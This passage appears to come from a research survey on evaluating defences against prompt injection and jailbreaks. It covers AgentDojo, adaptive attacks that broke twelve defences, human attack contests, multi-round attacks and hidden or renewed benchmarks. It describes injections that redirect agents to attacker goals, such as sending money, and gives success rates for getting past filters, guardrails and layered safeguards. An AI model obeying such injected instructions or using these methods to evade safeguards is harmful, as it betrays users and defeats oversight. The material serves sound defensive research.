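*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of these problems because it tests prompt injection, where the attacker usually wants the model to take an action. The benchmark gives a language model tools to read and change a simulated set of accounts. A model that uses tools to carry out tasks is called an agent.

A user task might be to pay a bill stored in a file. An injection task is the attacker's goal, such as getting the agent to send money to the attacker's account. AgentDojo combines every user task with every injection task in the same setting:

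| Setting | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (workplace messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel booking | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

Each task comes with a short program that checks whether the agent completed it, mostly by comparing the accounts before and after the run. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge because hidden instructions that fool the agent might fool the judge too.

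They report three figures:

- **Benign utility** is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of combinations in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- **Targeted attack success rate** is the share of combinations in which the attacker's goal is met.

A defence needs to be judged on all three measures because an agent that does nothing would have an attack success rate of zero. Weaker models could also seem secure because they failed to complete the attacker's task even when they tried, so more capable models were often easier to attack.

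A plain message telling the agent to do the attacker's task before the user's succeeded against GPT-4o in up to 47.7% of cases. Choosing the most effective of four messages for each case raised success rates by about another 10%. Debenedetti and colleagues cite Carlini's critique of DEEPSEC for this method of combining attacks.

The best of the simple defences, which makes the agent choose its tools before it reads anything an outsider could have written, reduced the success rate to 7.5%. An agent that has chosen only a tool for reading email cannot then send any. The defence fails when the agent can't plan its tools in advance, or when the user's task needs the same tools as the attacker's, as it does in 17% of the benchmark's pairings of user and attacker tasks. The result therefore depends heavily on which tasks the benchmark includes.

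Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo for other people to extend, for two reasons. First, prompt injection had no standard attack in 2024 comparable to AutoAttack or GCG, which search for inputs that defeat the particular model under test. It had only general-purpose messages. Second, it is easy to build a weak defence that stops a strong standard attack but no other, as the image defences had shown. Researchers can add tasks, attacks and defences to AgentDojo. A new attack is a function that takes the attacker's goal and returns text for each place the attacker controls. A new defence is a component that fits between the model and its tools.

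The benchmark has since grown to 949 combinations, and people still use it. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) applied it to 13 models from six providers.

### Simple filters and saturated tests

Extensibility helps only if researchers actually use stronger attacks. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested a simple defence, the Sanitizer, on AgentDojo and three other benchmarks. It is a language model that reads the result of each tool call, together with the user's task, and removes anything that looks like an injected instruction before passing the text on to the agent. They used the same instructions for the Sanitizer on every benchmark. These are the results with GPT-4o:

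| Benchmark | Attack success without a defence | With the Sanitizer | Benign utility without a defence | With the Sanitizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 57.7% | 0% | 83.0% | 74.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | 68.8% | 16.3% | 72.8% | 64.3% |
| InjecAgent, basic attacks | 8.3% | 0.3% | Not measured | Not measured |
| τ-bench, with added attacks | 56.1% | 0% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

The paper's abstract claims perfect security on all four benchmarks, which is wrong for Agent Security Bench and slightly overstated for InjecAgent. On AgentDojo, the Sanitizer and a much more elaborate defence, CaMeL, both reduced the usual attack's success rate to zero, and published rates for two others, PromptArmor and Melon, are below 1%. That attack's success rate can therefore no longer show which of these four defences is most secure.

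Bhagwatkar and colleagues blame the attacks, many of which use fixed phrases or special formatting that a language model easily recognises. When they adapted the attacks to each defence on the Slack tasks, 30% got past the Sanitizer and 75.5% got past PromptArmor, although the two had looked almost equally secure under the standard attack.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also found faults in the benchmarks. Agent Security Bench counts an attack as successful if the agent uses a tool that belongs to the attacker, but it added these tools to the agent's selection even when the agent had not chosen them. When the researchers let the agent choose freely from the full set, which still included the attacker's tools, attack success fell from about 74% to 9%, so most of the apparent vulnerability had come from the test itself. The benchmark also measures usefulness by whether the agent called certain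 tools, so an agent that calls every tool can get a perfect score without completing the task.

InjecAgent does not measure usefulness, so a filter that deletes everything would look ideal. Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using both benchmarks to test security.

AgentDojo's faults were smaller. Some injections replaced information the agent needed, such as the amount on a bill, so the agent could not complete the user's task even if it ignored the attacker. Some checks were also too strict. In one task, the agent had to send a colleague a summary, and the check failed if the colleague received any other message. Correcting such cases raised GPT-4o's utility under attack from 60.9% to 72.2% with no change to the model.

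Bhagwatkar and colleagues released the corrected version as AgentDojo-Revised. Papers that report AgentDojo results now have to state which version they used, because the 11-point difference between the two versions is larger than the Sanitizer's loss of benign utility on the same benchmark.

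## Language-model defences retested against adaptive attackers (2025 to 2026)

Two larger studies tested eight and twelve defences with attacks designed for each one, as the retests of image defences had done. Their results were similar to those of Bhagwatkar and colleagues.

### Eight defences against prompt injection

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences for agents. Three try to detect injections, using a small trained classifier, a language model that answers yes or no, or a perplexity filter. Four change what the agent reads, by adding a warning, marking off outside material, repeating the user's request after it, or paraphrasing it. The eighth trains the model to ignore injected instructions.

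Zhan and colleagues tested defences on 100 cases from InjecAgent, using agents built on two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B. The attackers used gradient-based methods and had white-box access to both the agent and the defence. Their attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defence. The trained classifier caught 61% of the original injections, but only 1% of the adaptive ones aimed at the Vicuna agent and 10% of those aimed at the Llama agent.

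For two of the defences, the team also tried an attack optimised against the undefended agent. The table gives the success rates of both attacks on the defended agent:

| Defence | Agent | Attack optimised without the defence | Attack optimised against the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| Perplexity filter | Llama 3 8B | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
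| Paraphrasing | Llama 3 8B | 8% | 54% |

These rates do not show how much each defence helps. Ordinary injections succeeded 56% of the time on the undefended Vicuna agent but 9% on the undefended Llama agent, so a rate above 50% on a defended Llama agent mainly reflects a stronger attack. To measure a defence's effect, an evaluator has to run an equally strong attack on the same agent without it. Zhan and colleagues also tested each defence alone and did not measure how well the agent still did its ordinary work.

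### Twelve defences and four classes of attacker

In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reported a retest of twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The team, listed for USENIX Security 2026 with members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, includes Carlini and Tramèr, who also worked on the image retests. They complain that most papers on language-model defences reuse a fixed list of old attack prompts or run a general-purpose attack on a small budget, which they consider worse than the practice in image research a decade earlier.

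The twelve defences work in four ways:

- **Prompting.** Spotlighting marks the text that the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds text optimised to discourage harmful answers.
- **Training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- **Filtering.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor use a separate detector to screen text.
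- **Secret knowledge.** Data Sentinel checks whether suspicious text stops a model from repeating a hidden key. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool call in both runs.

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker: gradient-based methods, reinforcement learning, automated search guided by a language model, and people. For each defence, they picked the attackers they thought most likely to succeed.

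The table shows the results of the search attack on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The median covers only the scenarios that the attack eventually broke.

| Defence | Model | Static attack | Adaptive search | Median queries | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
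| Prompt Sandwiching | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| MetaSecAlign | Its own model | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |
| Spotlighting | MetaSecAlign | 1% | 99% | 37 | 68% |

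The attack success rate originally reported for MetaSecAlign was 2%. On HarmBench, the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. It also succeeded against StruQ in every case tested. Against Data Sentinel, the attackers got the model to do their task instead of the user's, and it did that task with over 80% accuracy, about as accurately as an undefended model would have.

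Nasr and colleagues report that static attacks on the two AgentDojo prompting defences succeeded as little as 1% of the time, compared with over 95% for their own attack. The 1% figure is for Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a combination of two defences. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the static attack succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% without it, so Spotlighting barely helped there even against a weak attack. Static testing was most misleading for MELON and PIGuard, against which the static attacks had a 0% success rate.

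On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never succeeded, with or without a defence, so it could not distinguish between defences. The search attack succeeded 75% of the time with no defence and 47% with Spotlighting. That drop is an exception to Nasr and colleagues' conclusion that prompting defences add no robustness, though they note that the search attack's results vary a lot from run to run.

PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the agent then completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a defence. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its advantage if adjusted to raise fewer false alarms.

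*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a separate retest on a small model, Qwen3-4B. The highest attack success rate against each defence averaged 21.7% with static attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. Attacks on PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign succeeded at most 50% of the time, well below the rates Nasr and colleagues reported. The lower rates don't prove that Nasr and colleagues overstated the problem, because the models differed and the retest's attacks may have been weaker.

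### The human attackers

Over 500 people entered a contest that Nasr and colleagues ran with $20,000 in prizes. The contest had 40 challenges built from AgentDojo tasks, and participants beat all of them. They could watch the agent act on each submission but did not know whether a defence was present.

The contest and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common. The search broke 69% of them, and the participants together broke all of them. Much of the human advantage came from the number of people trying, because a scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it. Hundreds of people may have tried, whereas the search ran once per scenario. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best broke 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two broke fewer than the search.

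A defence can also make successful attacks rare and still have a collective rate of 100%. In one challenge with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% with MELON. At those rates, an attacker would need about nine submissions per success without a defence and about 250 with MELON. The rates depend on who took part and how hard they tried. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger share of submissions succeeded with Spotlighting (43.7%) than without it (28.8%).

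Nasr and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot yet rely on automated attacks alone, because these attacks are less dependable against language models than PGD is against image classifiers.

### Attackers with a limited budget

Nasr and colleagues warn that their success rates should not be used to rank the defences, because they tested different defences with different benchmarks and attackers. They also gave the attackers ample computing power, since they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken rather than how much effort that would take. They accept that filters are useful for stopping some unsophisticated attacks.

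A test with a limited budget could measure that benefit. If *qᵢ* is the number of queries an attacker needs to succeed in scenario *i*, the success rate within a budget of *B* queries is:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(B)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[q_i\le B\big]$$

On AgentDojo, the search broke half of the Gemini 2.5 Pro scenarios within 13 queries when there was no defence. With PIGuard, it broke 71% in total and half of those (about 36% of all scenarios) within 46 queries, so PIGuard slowed the attacker considerably. MELON slowed the search much less, since it still broke about 45% of scenarios within 20 queries.

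The attacker's budget still matters with newer models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries but only 66% at the maximum budget.

The realistic query budget depends on the attacker's situation. An attacker who can buy the same product can test attacks on their own account and send the victim only the one that works. A query limit is more realistic when the attacker cannot get a copy of the defended system, or when its operator notices and blocks repeated attempts.

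An attack's strength depends on its method as well as its number of queries. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B. One, a guard model, cut the success rate of a search attack from 74% to 3%, but let 19% through when the attacker was a language model with a thirtieth as many queries. An evaluator who used only the search attack would have greatly overrated the guard.

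Researchers have proposed several ways to account for attackers' effort. *Fair ASR* (2026) argues for giving all jailbreak attacks the same number of calls to the target model, because many evaluations keep each attack's original settings. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures the computing an attack uses, and reports that the amount needed to breach a model varies up to about fivefold with the type of harm. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the dollar cost of finding a reusable jailbreak and confirming that it works reliably.

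Some developers of new defences now state the attacker's budget. In *AttriGuard* (2026), the attacker knows how the defence works and has 200 tries per case. That seems a reasonable limit, since Nasr and colleagues' search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. But the developers ran this attack on their own defence, so the result still needs independent testing.

### Attacks over several rounds

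*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which one language model attacks another for up to 15 rounds. The attacker keeps every earlier attempt and response, so it can learn from failed attempts, while the defender starts afresh each round. A program checks the defender's output against the rules of the task.

They used three models as both attackers and defenders in 21 scenarios, for a total of 945 contests. The last two columns of the table come from a follow-up with 60 contests per defender in each scenario:

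| Defender | Success in the first round | Success within 15 rounds | Leaks a secret from the session | Accepts a false claim of authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% | 63% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% | 23% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% | 20% | 78% |

An evaluator who scored only the first round would have found all three models almost perfectly secure. The attack success rate was still rising at round 15, so the later figures are not an upper limit. (Jain and colleagues' ICML abstract gives slightly higher 15-round figures, 8.3% to 19.0%.) Success rates also varied widely between tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest overall rate but leaked the session secret most often.

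A control experiment shows that the attackers gained from learning as well as from repetition. In three scenarios, attackers who could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests. Attackers without that history won none, although they also had 15 attempts.

Memory can also help the defender. With the same instructions, the attacker's success rate was 57% against a defender that started afresh each round and 31% against one that remembered earlier rounds. An attacker who can open new sessions at will can avoid this protection.

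Jain and colleagues also replayed successful attacks, which worked in 67% of trials on the same model but in only 12% on a different one. A stored list of attacks collected against one model can therefore make another look much safer than it is.

The difference between the first and later rounds is partly due to the benchmark's design, because Jain and colleagues revised the scenarios to allow attacks to succeed over several rounds. The same ratio may not hold for other tasks. The models also had no real tools, and most combinations of attacker, defender and scenario were tested in only five contests.

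### Layered defences and defences outside the model

Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks got past several filters used together. In principle, two filters that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss only 1%, provided that their failures are independent. If their miss rates are *p₁* and *p₂* and their failures have correlation *ρ*, the share that passes both is:

$$p_{12}=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

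With a correlation of 0.5, this share is 5.5%, more than five times the share for independent filters. Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that even this formula applies only when both filters judge the same inputs. An attacker who targets the whole system can look for inputs that pass both, and one filter may change what the next one reads.

In their own tests, only two of the seven safeguards clearly reduced the search attack's success rate. One was the guard model, and the other lowered it only from 74% to 65%. The complete set wrongly refused 83% of harmless test requests, more than the 60% implied by measuring each safeguard separately.

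Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar defences, which make the agent plan its actions before it reads outside text. Attacks on such defences could not have succeeded in most of their scenarios. A fair test would need scenarios in which the agent's plan depends partly on what it reads. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a procedure for testing defences that control the agent's actions from outside the model. The paper leaves open how well these defences resist strong, optimised attacks.

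There is some encouraging evidence for safeguards written in ordinary program code. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When a program checked each answer before the user saw it, no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. But protecting a known secret is a favourable case, because developers can specify in advance what the program should look for. Writing a rule that recognises every harmful payment or email is much harder.

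### Refusals credited to the wrong component

An evaluator can inflate a defence's score by using a weak attack or by giving the defence too much help. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) found the second problem with guardrails, separate models that check a request before the main model answers it.

If the guardrail blocks a request, the user gets a fixed refusal message. If it lets the request through, the main model may still refuse. Most papers report only the combined result, but an evaluator can separate the two by counting the fixed messages. If the guardrail blocks *G* requests and the main model refuses *M* of the rest, the guardrail's share of the refusals is:

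$$\mathrm{share}=\frac{G}{G+M}$$

Zhang and colleagues tested a text-only guardrail with two open models, using 100 HarmBench requests each time. They changed only what the guardrail read:

| What the guardrail read | Guardrail blocks | Model refusals | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder text, with the request in an image | 0 | All | 0% |
| The disguised request that the attacker sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
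| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

In real use, a guardrail receives only the attacker's disguised request. A benchmark also stores the plain request behind it, and its code can pass that version to the guardrail by mistake. Attack success was 1% when the guardrail received the plain request, compared with 25% to 48% when it received what the attacker had sent. A reader would naturally credit the guardrail with the lower rate, which actually came from the benchmark's error.

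The size of the error depends on how a defence uses what it reads. The largest apparent benefit of ECSO, a defence for models that also accept images, shrank from 63 points to a statistically insignificant 3 when ECSO read only the attacker's text. A defence that paraphrases the request and takes a majority vote scored almost the same either way.

Zhang and colleagues traced the problem to published test code that did not distinguish between the two versions of a request. They found similar weaknesses in other published code but no other scores inflated by the mistake, so they describe it as a hazard rather than a widespread error. The guardrail's share also doesn't measure how much harm it prevents, because blocking a request that the main model would have refused anyway raises that share without making the system safer.

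### Why a defence claim is easier to overturn

*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, by a different Zhang (2026), calls attack claims "existential" and defence claims "implicitly universal". One working example proves an attack claim, which remains true of the tested version even after the developer fixes the fault. A defence claim covers every attack its threat model allows, including those nobody has invented yet, so a single counterexample can overturn it.

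This gives researchers poor incentives. If they look hard for a way to break their own defence and find one, they may have nothing to publish, while another team can publish the same break later. Attack papers have a different weakness, because researchers can choose favourable conditions, such as one version of one model, and report a true result that is little help in judging practical danger.

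Zhang argues that the field rewards attacks too much. In the reference lists of 16 review papers, Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The ratio was 2.1 to 1 for papers from security conferences and journals and 1.12 to 1 for papers from AI venues. At NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, defence papers slightly outnumbered attack papers.

These ratios depend heavily on which reviews Zhang included. One review of black-box attacks cites 172 attack papers and five defence papers, while a review of provable robustness cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. If a paper is counted once for each review it appears in, the overall ratio is 1.4. It falls to 1.1 without the black-box review and rises to 1.9 without the provable robustness review. The counts are therefore weak evidence of how much the field favours attacks.

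Zhang also considers the objections that researchers may need to understand how systems fail before they can protect them, and that the main obstacle may be deploying existing defences rather than inventing more. Zhang accepts that both may be true in some areas, but finds the first less convincing where researchers have studied the attacks for years.

Many attack papers introduce a new attack or break an undefended model, so a surplus of them would not mean that researchers retest defences often enough. Carlini and colleagues already found retests scarce in 2019. To make retests easier, Nasr and colleagues ask inventors of defences to release their code and provide a simple way for others to attack the defence by hand. Those who retest defences need to share their code too. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* reports that earlier adaptive attacks are hard to compare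 because few have reproducible implementations.

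## Ways of keeping a benchmark current (2025 to 2026)

No model newer than 2024 has joined RobustBench's leaderboard, and the usual attack on AgentDojo no longer separates the best defences from one another. Old attacks can also rank models wrongly. Talluri counts the reliability of fixed attack suites among the field's unresolved disputes, because new attacks can reverse leaderboard rankings. Organisers have five main ways of keeping a test current, and each renews a different part of it:

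| Approach | What it keeps current | Main cost | Comparison over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Test items that developers haven't trained on | Outsiders can't freely check the results | Good, while the test stays secret and unchanged |
| Regular renewal | The tasks | Writing and checking new tasks | Needs shared tasks or models to link one edition to the next |
| Contests with human attackers | The attacks | Prizes and recruitment | Weak, because different people enter each time |
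| Automated attackers | The attacks | Computing | Weak, unless each new attacker also retests the old defences |
| Organised upkeep | Software, judges and the list of models | Staff, and reliance on whoever pays them | Depends on how much the maintainers change at once |

### The MLCommons test with hidden attacks

Developers who can read a benchmark's prompts can train a model to refuse them, which improves its score without making it more robust in general. Something like this probably happened after JailbreakBench published its prompts. MLCommons, a consortium that runs shared AI benchmarks, keeps its attacks secret, partly to prevent such training and partly to avoid helping real attackers.

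*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm, such as violent crime and privacy violations. Each model answered the requests as written and then in versions disguised by jailbreaks. The attacker sends one message and sees only the model's answer. MLCommons took its twelve attacks from research papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and left one out of the results because the judge could not assess it properly.

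The main measure is the resilience gap, the drop in the share of safe answers when the attacks are added:

$$\mathrm{RG}=\mathrm{NVR}_{\text{baseline}}-\mathrm{NVR}_{\text{attack}}$$

The non-violating response rate (NVR) is the share of answers that comply with MLCommons' safety standard. It fell from 88.92% without an attack to 81.35% with one, a resilience gap of 7.57 percentage points.

An ordinary attack success rate counts every unsafe answer as a success for the attack, including those the model would have given anyway. The resilience gap subtracts these, but it can mislead on its own. A model that gives unsafe answers 60% of the time with or without an attack has a gap of zero.

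Attacks raised the share of unsafe answers most for the harms that models usually refuse to help with. For violent crime, the share rose from 1.56% (three out of 192) without an attack to 16.67% with one. For sexual content, it fell slightly, from 20.31% to 17.67%.

Three models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without one. They may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused, or they may not have understood the disguised requests. The judge may also have failed to understand some of their answers. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell which explanation is right.

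The three smallest models had an average gap of about 21 points, so the five larger ones must have averaged roughly zero. Maple and colleagues call this difference preliminary. It also depends on their cutoff of 31 billion parameters, which puts Gemma 4 31B among the larger models. Moving that model to the smaller group would cut the group's average gap to less than 16 points.

As in the 2017 NeurIPS contest, averaging over attacks also hides how much a determined attacker could achieve. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, compared with 12.0% to 14.9% for four other types. If MLCommons scored each request by the most effective attack, and counted the plain request as one of the attacker's options, no model could have a negative gap.

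### The judge's errors

Measured against human labels, the automated judge missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Maple and colleagues had tuned it to miss few unsafe answers, which tends to produce more false alarms.

These published error rates cannot apply to the main test, so readers can't use them to correct its results. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe answers would report an unsafe rate of at least 37.9% even for a perfectly safe model, but the reported rates were 11.08% and 18.65%. The judge must have raised far fewer false alarms in the main test, perhaps because many of the answers were plain refusals.

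The judge's errors may also affect the size of the gap. Disguised requests often produce oddly formatted answers, which are harder to judge. If the judge wrongly flags these answers more often than ordinary ones, some of the 7.57 points come from its errors rather than the models' behaviour.

The human labels have limits too. Nine people labelled the first 40 of the 859 answers, and their agreement score on whether each was unsafe was 0.88, but one person labelled the rest. Maple and colleagues advise against treating the unsafe rates as precise. They grade each model relative to a reference model, which removes some of the error that affects all models equally.

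### What secrecy costs

MLCommons publishes its scoring rules, its classification of attacks and the judge's error rates, but withholds the attacks, the disguised prompts and the judge's exact configuration. It also withholds each model's results by type of harm, because it can't yet give reliable margins of error for them. Approved auditors and researchers can see the full records. By the time of the report, a member organisation had reviewed the attack code.

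A mistake in the first results shows why such access matters. One attack used Qwen 2.5 7B to write its prompts, and the team had also used that model to choose the attacks' settings. Qwen 2.5 7B was also one of the eight models tested, and this overlap may have made it look less robust than it is. The team found part of the overlap only after running the test, disclosed it, and calculated that removing the affected attack would not change the model's grade. An ordinary reader could not have discovered the problem, because the list of attacks is secret.

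The benchmark is also only partly secret, because all 264 plain requests came from a public practice set of about 12,000. Developers could have trained on them. MLCommons plans to draw future plain requests from a private set.

Protecting the prompts also limits which models MLCommons can test. MLCommons left out closed commercial models partly because it cannot control what their owners do with the prompts sent to them. The results therefore provide no direct evidence about those products.

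A benchmark can instead publish some of its tasks and hide the rest. *CWE-bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on computer security, found that eleven agents ranked similarly on its public and hidden tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.82. Their scores on the two sets differed by 2.7 points on average. For a new benchmark, the hidden tasks add little to the ranking. They will be more useful later, when scores rising faster on the public tasks than on the hidden ones would suggest that developers had trained on the public tasks.

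A hidden test could in principle stay the same for years, which would make old and new scores comparable. MLCommons scores are not yet comparable, because versions 0.5 and 1.0 used different models, requests, attacks and judging. The reported gap for text models fell from 19.8 points to 7.57, but Maple and colleagues therefore warn against reading the drop as an improvement in safety. Version 1.1 will again change the judge, the source of the requests and the range of attacks.

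### Updating tasks like a price index

*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) proposes that organisers update a security benchmark's tasks as software, attacks and defences develop, much as statisticians update the basket of goods in a consumer price index as people's shopping habits change. The proposal concerns AI agents that do security work, such as finding flaws in programs, but tests of defences go stale in the same way.

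New tasks could come from contests held every few months, or from a program that turns newly reported software flaws into tests. Agents could also write tasks for other agents. This would save human effort, but an agent that shares the tested agent's blind spots might never write a task that exposes them.

Abdelnabi and colleagues also consider testing agents on live systems. Such a test is always current, but it could damage those systems, and nobody can repeat it under the same conditions. They think it may be more practical to keep a stable set of tasks for comparison over time and add a second set that changes.

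The stable tasks provide comparable scores, which the changing tasks can't do because they have no past results. The changing tasks keep the benchmark relevant as the stable ones slowly go stale.

Organisers can also link two editions by running some of the same models on both. Suppose attacks succeed against model A 30% of the time in the old edition and 45% in the new one. Model B, tested only in the new edition, has a rate of 40%. B is more robust than A on the same tasks, although comparing its 40% with A's old 30% would suggest the opposite. This method works only if the old models can still be run. Researchers can store open-weight models, but a company may withdraw a closed model at any time.

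### New tasks from observed failures

*MobileJailBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) already adds tasks in a regular way. It tests AI agents that operate a simulated phone with 28 apps. A malicious user tries to get the agent to do something harmful, and a program compares the phone's state before and after to see whether the harm occurred.

When an attack exposes a weakness, an AI agent studies the record of the failure and drafts a new task that tests the same weakness in another setting. The draft must pass four reviews, which check that the simulated phone supports the task, the action would be harmful even without alarming words, the task includes usable data, and there is a plausible victim. The scoring program must then report no harm in the phone's starting state and harm after the intended change. Finally, a recorded run must show that an agent can complete the task through the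 phone's screen.

Accepted tasks wait for the next release:

$$\mathcal{T}^{(r+1)}=\mathrm{Freeze}\Big(\mathcal{T}^{(r)}\cup\{\hat{\tau}:\mathrm{Adm}(\hat{\tau})=1,\ \mathrm{Novel}(\hat{\tau},\mathcal{T}^{(r)})=1\}\Big)$$

Here *T*⁽ʳ⁾ is the set of tasks in release *r* and *τ̂* is a proposed task. "Adm" is 1 if the proposed task passes the checks, and "Novel" is 1 if it differs enough from existing tasks. The set stays fixed within a release, so everyone who tests a model on that release uses the same tasks.

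Wang and colleagues added 50 tasks in this way and tested ten models on them, five of which are shown in the table. The last column gives the share of new tasks in which the agent took at least one step towards the harmful goal, whether or not it reached that goal.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack success, openly harmful requests | Attack success, disguised requests | Attack success, new tasks | Harmful step, new tasks |
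|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 90.0% | 84.3% | 92.9% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.0% | 25.7% | 41.4% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 50% | 68% |
| Kimi K3 | 60.0% | 27.1% | 40.0% | 50% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.0% | 38.6% | 24.3% | 36% | 96% |

Qwen3.5-122B seems to be the model whose failures inspired the new tasks, so its high rate is unsurprising. The tasks also worked on the nine other models 36% to 82% of the time, so the weaknesses are not limited to one model.

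The new tasks changed the ranking as well. GPT-5.5 had resisted attacks better than Gemini 3.1 Pro on both kinds of older task but did worse on the new ones. The 16-point difference is eight tasks out of 50, so chance may explain some of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest attack success rate on the new tasks, but it took a harmful step in 96% of them and completed fewer than half of its ordinary tasks. Much of its apparent safety probably comes from a lack of skill.

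MobileJailBench also adapts its attacks to each model within a release. This extra search raised the average attack success rate across ten models from 69.6% to 85.9%. Two models may therefore face different prompts, but the attacker's harmful goal stays the same.

Each release of MobileJailBench keeps all the earlier tasks, so researchers can still score a new model on the old tasks alone. But if models learn to refuse the oldest tasks, those tasks will lower the overall attack success rate and hide newer weaknesses. Wang and colleagues avoid this by reporting results on the new tasks separately.

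### Contests with human attackers

Public contests can keep a benchmark current by supplying new attacks instead of new tasks. They are more useful for language models than for image classifiers, because automated attacks on language models are less dependable. Nasr and colleagues also describe these automated attacks as slow, expensive and hard to tune, and report that contestants still break models and defences that have withstood them.

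An organiser who keeps a contest open, or repeats it every few months, can collect attacks that programs would miss, but has to attract skilled people each time, usually with prizes.

Results from different rounds are hard to compare because the number and skill of the entrants change. If each entrant independently has a 2% chance of breaking a defence, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64% with 50 entrants and almost 100% with 500. Organisers can make rounds easier to compare by reporting the success rate per attempt and including a few old defences in every round.

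They can also save the successful attacks and use them to test later models. The saved attacks then become a static list, and Jain and colleagues' replay test showed that attacks that beat one model rarely work on another.

### AI agents that attack defences

AI agents could do some of the work that required experts in earlier retests of image defences. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how well they do it. An agent receives the code of a published image defence, 1,000 images, and a limit on how much it may change them, usually 8/255. It must return altered images within that limit. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on unaltered images.

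Of the benchmark's 75 defences, 51 are real implementations from 46 research papers. The other 24 are published defences rewritten for a self-study course to make them easy to analyse. They show whether an agent can find a defence's weakness without having to work through difficult code.

The results below combine the first version of the paper, from March 2025, with the conference version that Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) presented in July:

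| Attacker | Course defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

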